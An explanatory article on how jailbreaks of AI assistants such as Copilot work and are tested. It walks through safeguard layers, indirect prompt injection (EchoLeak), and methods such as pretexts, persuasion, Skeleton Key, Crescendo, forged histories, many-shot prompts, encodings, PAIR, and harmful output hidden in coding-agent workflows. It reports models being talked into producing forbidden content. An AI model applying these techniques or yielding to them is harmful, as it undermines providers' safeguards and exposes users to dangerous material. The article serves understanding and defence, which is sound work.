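# How jailbreaks and harmful outputs are found in AI assistants such as Copilot

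## What is a jailbreak, and what is it meant to get past?

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI assistant to produce something its provider's safeguards are meant to prevent. Assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks such as sending email. Each is built on a large language model, a program that its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the words that come next. These models can produce material that no provider wants to supply, such as malicious software and instructions for weapons. Providers therefore write policies on what their assistants may not do. Harmful output is any content or action that these policies forbid, and a safeguard is any measure against it, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, limiting access, or watching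 accounts for abuse.

Copilot is Microsoft's name for a family of assistants. Consumer Copilot is a chat app for people with personal accounts, Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside office programs such as Word and Outlook, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code. Their safeguards come in layers, and following a request through those layers makes a jailbreak easier to understand.

### The path of a refused request

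Microsoft's security blog (2024) introduces jailbreaks with the example of a user who asks an assistant how to build a firebomb. Most language models have that knowledge from their training, but filters and other techniques keep the assistant from sharing it. Microsoft's transparency note for consumer Copilot (2026) describes the order of events when a user asks that assistant a question.

Before the user types anything, Microsoft has written a system message, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies the conversation. It might include an instruction not to give information that could lead to bodily, emotional or financial harm. Because Microsoft writes it without knowing what users will ask, the message can contain only general rules. It is text and can't enforce those rules, so it works only as far as the model follows them.

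Copilot sends the user's message, the conversation so far and the system message through several input classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for harmful requests. They would probably block a plainly worded question about firebombs. Because they also receive the earlier turns, they have some chance of catching a request that the user has spread over several messages. They run before Copilot fetches any web pages or writes an answer, so they cannot check either. They also cannot identify who typed a request from its wording, since a thriller writer and an arsonist may send the same sentence.

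If the message passes, Copilot decides whether the answer needs material from the web and which of several language models should write it. The chosen model receives the message, the recent conversation, the system message and any search results. Safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse, takes effect at this stage. The model has more context than the input classifiers had, but it receives all of it as text. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often fail to distinguish a provider's instructions from other people's data. The paper comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products with permission to find their failures. A model's output for the same input also varies by chance, so a question it refuses once may get an answer on another try.

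Documents and tools matter more in the workplace product. According to Microsoft's application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant can add text to the prompt from the user's files and from Microsoft Graph, which gives access to an organisation's emails, chats and documents. The main safeguard here is that Copilot may fetch only what the user could already open. This rule doesn't depend on what a document contains, so Copilot can still fetch a stranger's email with instructions hidden in it. According to Microsoft's security documentation, separate classifiers address that danger, and the user must start or approve sensitive actions such as sending a message. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences from deterministic ones. Classifiers are probabilistic because they catch only some proportion of attacks, while blocking a known route for stealing data is deterministic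 because the route stays closed whatever the model writes.

If the model writes the firebomb instructions after all, output classifiers check the response before the user gets it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a flag can lead the system to withhold the text or change the subject. Unlike input classifiers, output classifiers can examine the answer itself, so they may catch what the earlier layers missed when a disguised question gets an answer in plain words. They cannot predict what the user will do with an answer that looks innocent.

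Unlike the measures described so far, account monitoring covers many conversations. Microsoft describes such a system for Azure OpenAI, through which it offers OpenAI's models to other businesses. The system scores each customer by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. An automated reviewer, which may itself be a language model, checks flagged material, and if its confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the text. Customers usually get an email and a chance to explain, but they can lose access for severe or recurring abuse.

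This kind of monitoring is slow, and a single successful attempt may never form a pattern. It also has gaps that Microsoft accepted to protect privacy. Approved customers with confidential data can have human review switched off. According to older Microsoft documentation, the workplace product, then called Copilot for Microsoft 365, had opted out of human review altogether and used real-time abuse monitoring instead. The customer's security staff can fill part of that gap, because Microsoft alerts them to attempted attacks and they can disable the user's account. In consumer Copilot, Microsoft may suspend people for serious or repeated violations.

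Other providers use much the same layers. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as protections on its model Claude Fable 5. To get the firebomb instructions, a user has to get a request past the input classifiers, get the model to answer it, and get the answer past the output classifiers. The user may still lose the account because of monitoring, but will already have the answer.

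### What is not a jailbreak

Microsoft has not used the word "jailbreak" consistently. Its 2024 introduction to the subject defines a jailbreak as any technique that can make a guardrail fail, and divides jailbreaks by who carries them out. In the "classic" kind, an authorised user tries to extend their own powers over the system. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system will process. Less than a month later, when Microsoft announced a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, it equated jailbreaks with *direct* prompt injection, which excludes attacks by third parties.

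The narrower usage is better because the two attacks have different victims. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The user asked only for a summary and may end up with malware. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets what they wanted. The defences differ too. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detection tool for developers, scans what the user types for attacks by the user, and documents and tool results for attacks by outsiders.

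EchoLeak, which Microsoft has since fixed, was a real case of indirect injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an innocent-looking email that silently altered the prompt Copilot worked from. Microsoft says the technique could, under certain conditions, extract limited data that the victim already had access to. As described above, an injected instruction can only reach what the user has permission to access. This limit offers less protection when the user, such as a finance director, can access a lot of sensitive data. Although jailbreaks are better known, Microsoft considers indirect attacks the greater risk because they can give an outsider access to privileged information.

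Unlike a jailbreak, an ordinary software flaw is a mistake in conventional code or configuration, such as a missing permission check, and it can give an attacker access without manipulating a model. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft made this distinction when he wrote about Skeleton Key. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) quotes him as saying that a jailbreak narrows the gap between what a model "is capable of doing" and "what it is willing to do". A jailbreak does not by itself expose another user's data or give an attacker control of the system.

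Yet Microsoft's introduction of the same month lists unauthorised data access among the possible results of a jailbreak. Both statements can be right, depending on how a developer has built the product. A jailbreak gives the user no new files if ordinary code enforces permissions, but it exposes records if the developer relies on the model to control who may see them. In that case, the design is as much at fault as the model. Attackers can also combine manipulating the model with running code. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test in which the red team used injected prompts to produce a script, then ran it to extract private user data.

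Finally, an assistant can give a harmful answer to someone who did not seek one. The red team's scheme for describing failures includes both adversaries, such as scammers, and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. In an example from Microsoft's transparency note, a user who asks for a picture of "fatherless children" might get children of only one race. Hate symbols can also turn up in generated images. A detector that looks for attacks can't catch these cases because there is no attack, so the provider has to rely on checks of the content itself and on better training. This is why Microsoft has its testers play both hostile and well-meaning users.

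### Hard cases

By this definition, a jailbreak requires the user to obtain something the provider's policy forbids and to get past a safeguard to do so. Some familiar cases meet only one of these conditions, and others meet both for one provider and neither for another.

Users often try to make an assistant reveal its system message. This is a jailbreak only if the company has tried to keep the message secret. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them, so getting Claude to reveal them is not a jailbreak. If another company tells its assistant to keep its instructions secret, getting the assistant to reveal them is a jailbreak, although it may do little damage.

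A novelist who asks for a violent scene is usually within the rules. Copilot usually writes the stories users ask for, though it may decline when a request contains certain terms. If a filter blocks a scene that the policy allows, the block is a false positive, and rewording the request to get the scene is not a jailbreak. This changes if the story contains working instructions for a weapon, which the policy forbids even in fiction.

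Permission can also depend on who is asking. In Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chat product, administrators can let chosen staff turn off harmful-content protection for text. Microsoft intends this for people such as investigators, lawyers and social workers, who may need to work with disturbing material. According to Microsoft's support page, the filter covers sexual material, violence, hate speech, fairness concerns and self-harm. Protections against prompt injection and biological threats stay on. An investigator may therefore receive an answer that the filter would withhold from a colleague. Microsoft warns that such an answer can still violate its code of conduct. The output may then be harmful by Microsoft's own rules, but the investigator hasn't got past a safeguard, because Microsoft provided the option to turn the filter off.

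Cybersecurity blurs the first condition as well, because so much of it is dual use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic says that in the riskier cases, whether a use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The company expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's consent, until it can better limit access to people it can trust. It also sets its classifiers to block many requests that it would prefer to allow, as a margin of safety. A user who gets a harmless request past these classifiers has defeated a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

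Getting an assistant to reveal forbidden information is a jailbreak under the definition, even if any search engine returns the same information. For example, if the policy bars the assistant from explaining how to build a firebomb, a user who extracts the explanation has jailbroken it. How serious the jailbreak is depends partly on what the attacker gained. A draft scale from Anthropic for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to any that adds nothing to the tools and information already available.

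### One name, several products

A report that someone has "jailbroken Copilot" does not identify which Copilot product was involved, and the products differ in the data they can reach. Copilot Chat uses the same software as Microsoft 365 Copilot to coordinate requests, but it cannot fetch an organisation's files, emails or chats by itself, as Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* explains. The user has to paste or upload them, or use an agent that has access. An email containing malicious instructions can therefore threaten Microsoft 365 Copilot while it is still in the mailbox, but it can threaten Copilot Chat only if the user brings it in one of these ways.

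The boundaries are also changing. Microsoft began merging its consumer and enterprise apps in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026). In September, Bishop's *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the revamped app added coding and always-on agents, which act for the user without waiting for each request.

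Copilot runs on more than one model. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a setting called Auto that chooses a model for each task, though employees can pick one from OpenAI or Anthropic if their organisation allows it. In October, GitHub released a similar feature, Copilot Fusion, which selects models and coordinates their work on a task (GitHub, 2026). The line-up changes quickly. On September 1, 2026, GitHub retired six models from most of its Copilot features and suggested replacements from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (GitHub, 2026). Availability also depends on location. In the rollout that Microsoft described in early 2026, Anthropic's models were off by default for customers in the UK and the EU Data Boundary, and unavailable in government clouds.

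Testing a model is therefore different from testing the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a bare model may fail against a finished system, and that testers who look only at the model will miss weaknesses in the parts around it. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack in which the user tampers with the record of the conversation. This is possible on services that rely on the user's own software to send the record back with each new message. Copilot and ChatGPT keep the record on their own servers, so the attack fails there even if it would have worked on the underlying model. EchoLeak is an example of a weakness outside the model, since it needed an assistant that reads the user's mail. A tester who reports a failure in Copilot should give the product, date and region along with the model, which Copilot chooses under Auto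 unless the tester picks one by hand.

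## Which loopholes do users exploit in conversation?

A user of a chat assistant can't change its code or its system message, so conversational jailbreaks work only through the text that the user gives the model. A user can misstate who is asking and why, apply social pressure, reinterpret the rules, or use earlier messages, real or forged, to make the model more likely to comply. The user can also write the request in a form that the safeguards handle badly, such as encoded text or a little-used language. Attackers often combine these methods.

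### False pretexts and roles

An assistant usually has only the user's word for who is asking and why. Users can exploit this with a false pretext, giving a legitimate reason for the request, such as owning the computer system they want to attack. In role-play, they ask the model to answer as a fictional character who would not refuse. Both methods can get past input classifiers, which can't distinguish these users from honest system owners and novelists. They also work on models with safety training, because a model that rejected every unusual reason would be of little use to people whose reasons are real.

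According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, when Microsoft's red team tested whether a model could run spoken scams, it used the pretext that no users would be harmed, and the model accepted the task. Criminals also use pretexts, and false claims of ownership were one of two methods that got past the safeguards in attackers' prompt logs read by researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group. Mascellino (2026) reported on these logs in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*.

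Role-play was the most successful of five conversational strategies that Cisco tried on 15 models, working in 29.89% of attacks (Conley and Chang, *Proprietary Problems*, 2026). The most successful single-prompt method was a form of impersonation, at 37.50%.

Better training can't solve this completely, because nothing in the conversation proves a user's claim is true. A provider can instead check users outside the conversation, or refuse the riskiest work whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic's approach to penetration testing, described earlier, does both.

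### Social persuasion

Unlike a pretext, persuasion need not make a request seem more legitimate. A compliment can change an assistant's answer to a request for a drug recipe, even though it doesn't make the recipe any safer to share. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper.

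The researchers, most of them at the Wharton School, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, so each model worked through the request before answering. In every conversation, they asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt using it and a control prompt of similar length and tone without it. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A language model then rated each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

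Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rates for the seven principles were:

| Principle | What the prompt relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having already agreed to a related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | The idea that other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% |
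| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The ranking of the principles by effect size is less certain, since Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects varied a good deal with the wording of each prompt. Commitment had the largest effect. In their example of it, the model has already answered an easier question, while the control asks only the difficult one. The effect may therefore come partly from the helpful answer already in the conversation, which is also how gradual escalation works.

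The choice of substances also limits the result. The researchers selected substances for which the models complied only some of the time, because a change would otherwise be hard to see. The pooled figures therefore show that persuasion shifts borderline decisions, but not how often it would work on a request that a model almost always refuses. Persuasion can still make a large difference when compliance starts low. In one case described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the request seemed to come from a relative instead of a stranger.

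This method targets the model's safety training. Persuasion uses ordinary social language, so a filter that looks for signs of attack will detect few, although it may still recognise the drug request itself. *Call Me A Jerk*, the researchers' preliminary study (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a bigger effect, with persuasion raising compliance by the older GPT-4o mini from 33.3% to 72.0%. Part of the difference may reflect progress, since the newer models sometimes identified the flattery in their written reasoning. But the earlier study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so the two results can't show how much the models improved. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared.

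### Adding to the rules

*Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024) describes a jailbreak in which the user asks a model to add to its guidelines instead of dropping them, which it has learned to refuse to do. The user tells the model to answer every request and put a warning in front of anything harmful. This looks like a small change in how to be careful, but a model that accepts it labels harmful content instead of refusing to produce it. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user justifies the request with a pretext about safety training and research.

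Between April and May 2024, Microsoft tested the method on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. The tasks covered subjects such as explosives, biological weapons, self-harm and racism. All seven models complied fully and attached the warning. Once a model had accepted the new rule, the user could ask for forbidden material directly.

Skeleton Key defeats safety training and the system message, but the requests that follow it are plainly worded, so input and output classifiers can still detect harmful content. Microsoft set Prompt Shields to detect the attack in models it manages on Azure and updated the models behind its Copilot assistants. It did not report the attack's success rate against Copilot before or after the update.

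OpenAI's GPT-4 refused the request in an ordinary user message but complied when it was in the system message. Users of most products can't write the system message, but developers can through the model's API, the interface that programs use to send it requests. Microsoft took the difference in responses as evidence that GPT-4 had learned to give system messages more weight than user messages. This training protects finished products, but it also gives more power to anyone who controls the system message.

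### Gradual escalation

A user can also reach forbidden material without asking for it outright. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced a method called Crescendo, in which the user opens with a harmless question on the general subject. In each later message, the user asks for slightly more and refers back to the model's last answer. The researchers, all at Microsoft, compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which people who have granted a small favour are more likely to grant a larger one.

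Researchers studied how an attack spread over three requests works in Llama 2 70B, whose internal probabilities they could inspect. They chose a mild goal, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and took the first word of a reply as a sign of agreement or refusal. The second request had a 36.2% chance of success on its own and a 99.99% chance after the opening question. The last request had a 99.9% chance after both earlier exchanges, but less than 1% when the researchers reworded it to name the swear word instead of referring to the model's own text. The attack still worked when they deleted the most influential sentence from the model's earlier answer, which suggests that the accumulated text as a whole made the difference.

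The researchers first tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on seven chat systems and models, with up to four attempts at each combination. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though an output filter on Google's Gemini service caught the text in two of these. They then automated the method, using GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages and judge the answers. The program attempted each of 50 tasks in ten runs of up to ten rounds. It succeeded at least once on 49 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. On average, single runs succeeded 56.2% of the time against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro.

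Crescendo initially got past filters that looked at one message at a time. In April 2024, Microsoft explained that no single message was a threat on its own, and that there was nothing for the model to flag because every step followed from what it had just written. The company extended its input filters to the whole conversation, which significantly weakened the attack even when the detectors stayed the same. Microsoft also added a separate AI system to check prompts and answers, and it updated the models behind Copilot. As with Skeleton Key, it published no success rates for Copilot.

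Training the model to resist has proved harder. One approach, circuit breakers, disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. In earlier research, it cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded against a model with circuit breakers. The automated scorer behind that figure did not always follow the researchers' definition of success, so they also carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

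As of July 2025, Russinovich and Salem knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters (*Crescendo*, 2025). This seems to conflict with Microsoft's account, a year earlier, of its input filter, which examines the whole conversation. The two accounts can both be true if the input filter made the attack less reliable without stopping it.

A filter that checks the whole conversation still doesn't check other conversations. According to Mascellino, the other method Talos found in the attackers' logs was splitting a task across several sessions. Each session may look harmless from beginning to end. A provider would have to connect the sessions by monitoring accounts, and an attacker could make that difficult by using several accounts.

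### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Cisco's tests compared single prompts with conversations on a larger scale, using 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang published the tests on May 27, 2026, and the press covered them widely in July. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. In a second set of tests, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies by adopting a persona, reframing a refused request or escalating gradually. This set had 1,456 conversations with 6,986 attacks, or nearly five attacks per conversation.

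Results for eight of the models show how much the two rankings differed:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
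| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed about equally often on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation. Switching on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in conversation. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts, but the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone. The two sets of tests used different methods of attack, and Cisco had deliberately chosen many difficult single prompts.

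Cisco sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection, but the study discloses its sample sizes and limits. Cisco tested models without the filters and system messages of a finished product, so the figures aren't failure rates for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The multi-turn rate also counts individual attacks, so the share of conversations in which an attacker succeeded at least once could be higher.

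Some press coverage made these points unclear. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, a finding the Wall Street Journal first reported. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the result for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning in the May study, which covered many subjects. It is not the success rate for questions about biological weapons on the three chatbots.

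Crescendo was the weakest of Cisco's five strategies, at 20.04%. This figure isn't comparable with the 49 successes in 50 tasks from 2024, so it doesn't show that defences improved fivefold. The models and goals were different, and a task counted as a success in 2024 if any of ten runs worked. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such choices matter. It tested five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful goals, with equal limits on turns and retries, and used several automated judges to score the results. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially with the limits and the judge.

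*MultiBreak* (2026), an academic benchmark, also supports Cisco's broader finding that conversations expose failures that single prompts miss. It compared conversations with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful goals, and the conversations exposed more weaknesses.

### A forged conversation history

Crescendo requires the user to lead the model into writing each helpful answer, but the Context Compliance Attack lets the user forge one. The user inserts a reply into the conversation history in which the assistant appears to offer the forbidden material, and then accepts the offer. The model continues as if it had made the offer itself.

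The attack is possible because a language model has no memory of the conversation apart from the record it receives with each message, so it has no way to check whether it wrote the replies attributed to it. Copilot and ChatGPT keep that record on their servers. Many other services leave it to the user's software, which saves the provider the cost of storage but lets the user change any part of the record, including the assistant's replies.

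Users of Copilot and ChatGPT can't rewrite the assistant's earlier replies in this way, so Microsoft says these products are not susceptible. A user can paste a forged exchange into a message, but the model receives it as part of the user's message, not as an earlier reply from the assistant. This protection is deterministic, but it covers only forged replies, and a Copilot user can still build up a real history one message at a time.

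In tests Microsoft published in March 2025, researchers tried the attack five times on each of 11 harmful tasks and checked the answers by hand. The attack worked on most tasks for nearly all the models, usually at the first attempt. It failed on every task with the two Llama 2 models and on five of the 11 with OpenAI's o1. The researchers also noticed that a model might become more likely to discuss related subjects after giving restricted information on one.

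The attack gets past safety training and any filter that checks only the newest message, which may be just a word of agreement. Microsoft proposed two fixes for services with an API. The provider can keep the history itself, which takes extra resources, or it can add a cryptographic signature to each record so that its servers can detect any change. Input and output filters can also help. None of these measures works against someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer, because that person controls everything the model reads. Microsoft suggests building signature checks into such models, but that would require changing how they process input.

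### Many examples in one prompt

Given several questions with answers in a certain style, a language model will usually answer the next question in the same way. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling a prompt with harmful requests, each followed by a compliant answer, before making the real request. Unlike a forged history, these examples can be part of the user's own message, so keeping the conversation history on the provider's servers doesn't prevent the attack.

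Russinovich and colleagues tested the method in their 2024 comparison. With 100 examples, it succeeded at least once on 43 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4, second only to Crescendo, and on 44 against Gemini Pro. These figures may understate the method's effectiveness, because the researchers had no access to the original code or the model that produced the original examples, and so rebuilt the attack with examples from another collection.

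The 128 examples suggested by the method's inventors came to about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), too many for the standard version of GPT-4 at the time, which could take only 8,000. Later models accept far longer prompts. The method works against safety training, but dozens of harmful requests in one prompt give an input classifier plenty to recognise. Russinovich and colleagues note that filters can effectively block jailbreaks with such identifiable content once the filters' makers know about them.

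### Encodings and less-used languages

Users can also change the form of a request while keeping its meaning, looking for a form that the model can interpret but its safeguards miss. They may write the request in base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, or draw its words with keyboard characters. A classifier trained mainly on plain English may miss such a request, and the model's safety training may have included few examples like it. Users can exploit a similar gap by writing in languages with little written material online.

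Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this loophole can grow as models improve. A large model may follow instructions in base64, while a smaller one is safe from the attack because it can't read them. They advise testers not to waste effort on encodings that a model doesn't understand. In the operation described earlier that ended in the theft of private data, Microsoft's red team began with prompts in a less widely used language to find out which internal functions the product could run.

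Among single-prompt methods, disguising a request appears less effective than openly trying to override the model's instructions. When Conley and Chang grouped their single prompts by the kind of manipulation, override attempts had the highest success rate, at 23.68%. Obfuscation, the group for disguised requests, ranked below the top two. Providers can counter disguised requests by decoding or translating text before checking it. Output classifiers also help, though an attacker may ask for the answer to be disguised too.

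### Machine-optimised text

A patient person could write any of the prompts described so far, but other methods use a computer to search for the right words. In one version, a program adds a string of characters to the end of a harmful request and repeatedly changes the string, keeping changes that make the model more likely to comply. It chooses them by calculating gradients, which indicate how each change would affect the model's output. This requires access to the model's internal values, so an attacker can't do it directly on a closed model such as GPT-4. The resulting string may look like gibberish, but researchers have also produced versions that read like normal text and are harder to notice.

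A second version needs only ordinary access to the target model. An attacking language model writes a prompt and, if the target refuses, uses the refusal to reword it. In the 2024 comparison by Russinovich and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), succeeded at least once on 38 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on 40 against Gemini Pro.

Both versions search for a weak spot in safety training, and if a filter blocks a prompt, they can try to work around that too. Filters can learn to recognise a known string or a prompt full of harmful examples. PAIR is harder to filter because it can produce a new, readable prompt for each task. The many failed attempts are easier to detect, and account monitoring can use them as a warning.

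### Do simple methods work as well as optimised ones?

After more than 80 operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team concluded that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and need access that most commercial systems don't give attackers. A finished product also has several parts, so combining simple tricks against different parts may achieve more than aiming one optimised string at the model. The team adds that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than optimised strings do.

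The criminals in the Talos logs relied on false claims and on dividing up their work, neither of which takes special skill. The Wharton experiments show that a slight change in social framing can matter. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated random attempts using one fixed strategy could work about as well as more elaborate ways of generating new strategies.

This evidence doesn't show that simple and optimised methods are equally powerful. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on experience and on a study of real attackers who evaded a detector of fraudulent web pages, which is a different kind of system from an AI assistant. The comparison in the Crescendo paper can't settle the question either, because it included no gradient-based attack. The winning method in that comparison was also not really manual, since GPT-4 wrote the messages, read the replies and revised its approach over as many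 as ten runs. Zhang and colleagues also found that design still matters. When they combined the best parts of Crescendo and another automated attack, the new attack outperformed both originals on 19 of 21 models.

Some defences have improved since the red team published its conclusion in January 2025. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests) for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000. A few minutes of clever conversation may no longer be enough to get models like these to answer the most dangerous requests.

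Microsoft's claim is therefore most convincing as advice to start with simple methods, since they take little effort and real attackers use them. If those methods fail, testers have learned little about what a well-funded attacker with automated tools could do.

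## Why can an assistant refuse in chat and comply in code, images or files?

The jailbreaks described so far all take place in conversation. Assistants now also edit files, run programs, read pictures and open documents written by other people. A model that has learned to refuse a request in one of these settings may still carry it out in another. The most striking evidence comes from GitHub Copilot.

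### Refusals in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot can work as a coding agent inside a programmer's editor, where it reads and writes files, runs the code and corrects mistakes over many exchanges. Kumar and Maple (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests in this kind of work. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, they gave the same requests to the same models in four settings.

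The researchers took 204 requests from three public collections. Hammurabi's Code, which covers harmful programming tasks such as writing malware, supplied 78. HarmBench and AdvBench, which cover a wider range of subjects, supplied 75 and 51. The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow* mentions two of the requests, one for a way to fool a breathalyser and the other for a guide to smuggling cash out of the United States. The researchers tried each request on two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), making 816 pairs of request and model in each setting.

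The researchers used three baselines. In the first, they typed the request into the chat. In the second, they asked the agent to read the request from a data file and answer it. In the third, they asked for a single code change that would include the harmful answer. The last two tested whether a model stops refusing whenever the request is in a file or the answer is part of a program. Neither explanation was correct. Each baseline produced 8 harmful answers in 816, all to requests from Hammurabi's Code, and half of them came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

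In the fourth setting, the researchers spread the harm across ordinary development work, and the models gave harmful answers in all 816 cases. The researchers supplied only the questions, and the models wrote all the harmful answers in files the agent was working on rather than in chat replies. The first harmful answers came after about six exchanges, and the researchers did not try to reduce that number.

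The researchers graded the answers by hand because automated judges can misread partial or heavily hedged ones. They counted an answer as harmful only if it was specific and usable and did what the request asked. Refusals, safe alternatives, general discussion, partial answers and bare warnings all counted as failed attacks. After the researchers' first check, two experts independently graded all 816 answers from the fourth setting, with letters in place of the models' names, and both marked every answer as harmful.

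The strict standard makes it unlikely that the result consists of empty answers that merely lacked a refusal. The experts' perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they never marked an answer as a failure, so the exercise couldn't show how well they could tell a usable answer from a weak one. Outsiders can't check the ratings either, because Kumar and Maple withheld the harmful answers and the exact prompts to prevent misuse.

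The result of 816 out of 816 does not mean that every attempt to misuse a coding agent will succeed. The researchers used one version of Copilot Chat between April and June 2026 and followed a fixed script. The agent usually handled the requests in small batches within a longer session, so the 816 answers are not independent attempts. All four models came from Anthropic or Google, and Copilot's line-up has changed since. The requests came from public benchmarks that developers can study, which may have made the models look more cautious in the baselines than they would be with unfamiliar requests. The Next Web wrote that nothing about the method is specific to Copilot. That may be true, but Kumar and Maple leave tests of rival tools such as Cursor, Cline and Windsurf to future work.

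They attribute the result to the role the request plays. In chat, the model has to decide whether to answer a harmful question. In the middle of a project, the same question is one more item to process, and declining it looks like leaving the job unfinished. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the fourth setting differed from the baselines in length as well as in the kind of work. The Crescendo experiments showed that a build-up of earlier messages can turn a refusal into compliance without any coding. The study didn't include an equally long conversation about something other than software, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

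Earlier research supports the broader claim that refusals in chat don't always carry over to other settings. Kumar and Maple cite one study in which models that refused requests in chat complied when operating a web browser, and another in which coding agents accepted risky operations more readily in code than in ordinary language. In a third, coding agents became easier to jailbreak as they moved from bare prompts to a fuller workspace. The Copilot result is extreme in size but consistent with these findings.

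A safeguard that checks only the chat could miss this kind of failure because the harmful text is in a file. Kumar and Maple therefore suggest inspecting the files an agent writes and monitoring the whole session. They acknowledge that professional AI testers also handle harmful requests in their code, and that nobody has yet worked out how to stop the misuse without obstructing these testers. The researchers informed the affected providers of their findings.

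### Text inside a picture

Changing the format of a request can be enough to get around a refusal, even without a long session. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of a vision language model, which takes an image and a typed prompt and answers in text. When Microsoft's red team typed requests for help with illegal activities, the model usually refused. When the team overlaid the same kind of request as text on an image, the model often complied. After trying a variety of techniques, the team concluded that the image input was much more vulnerable than the text input.

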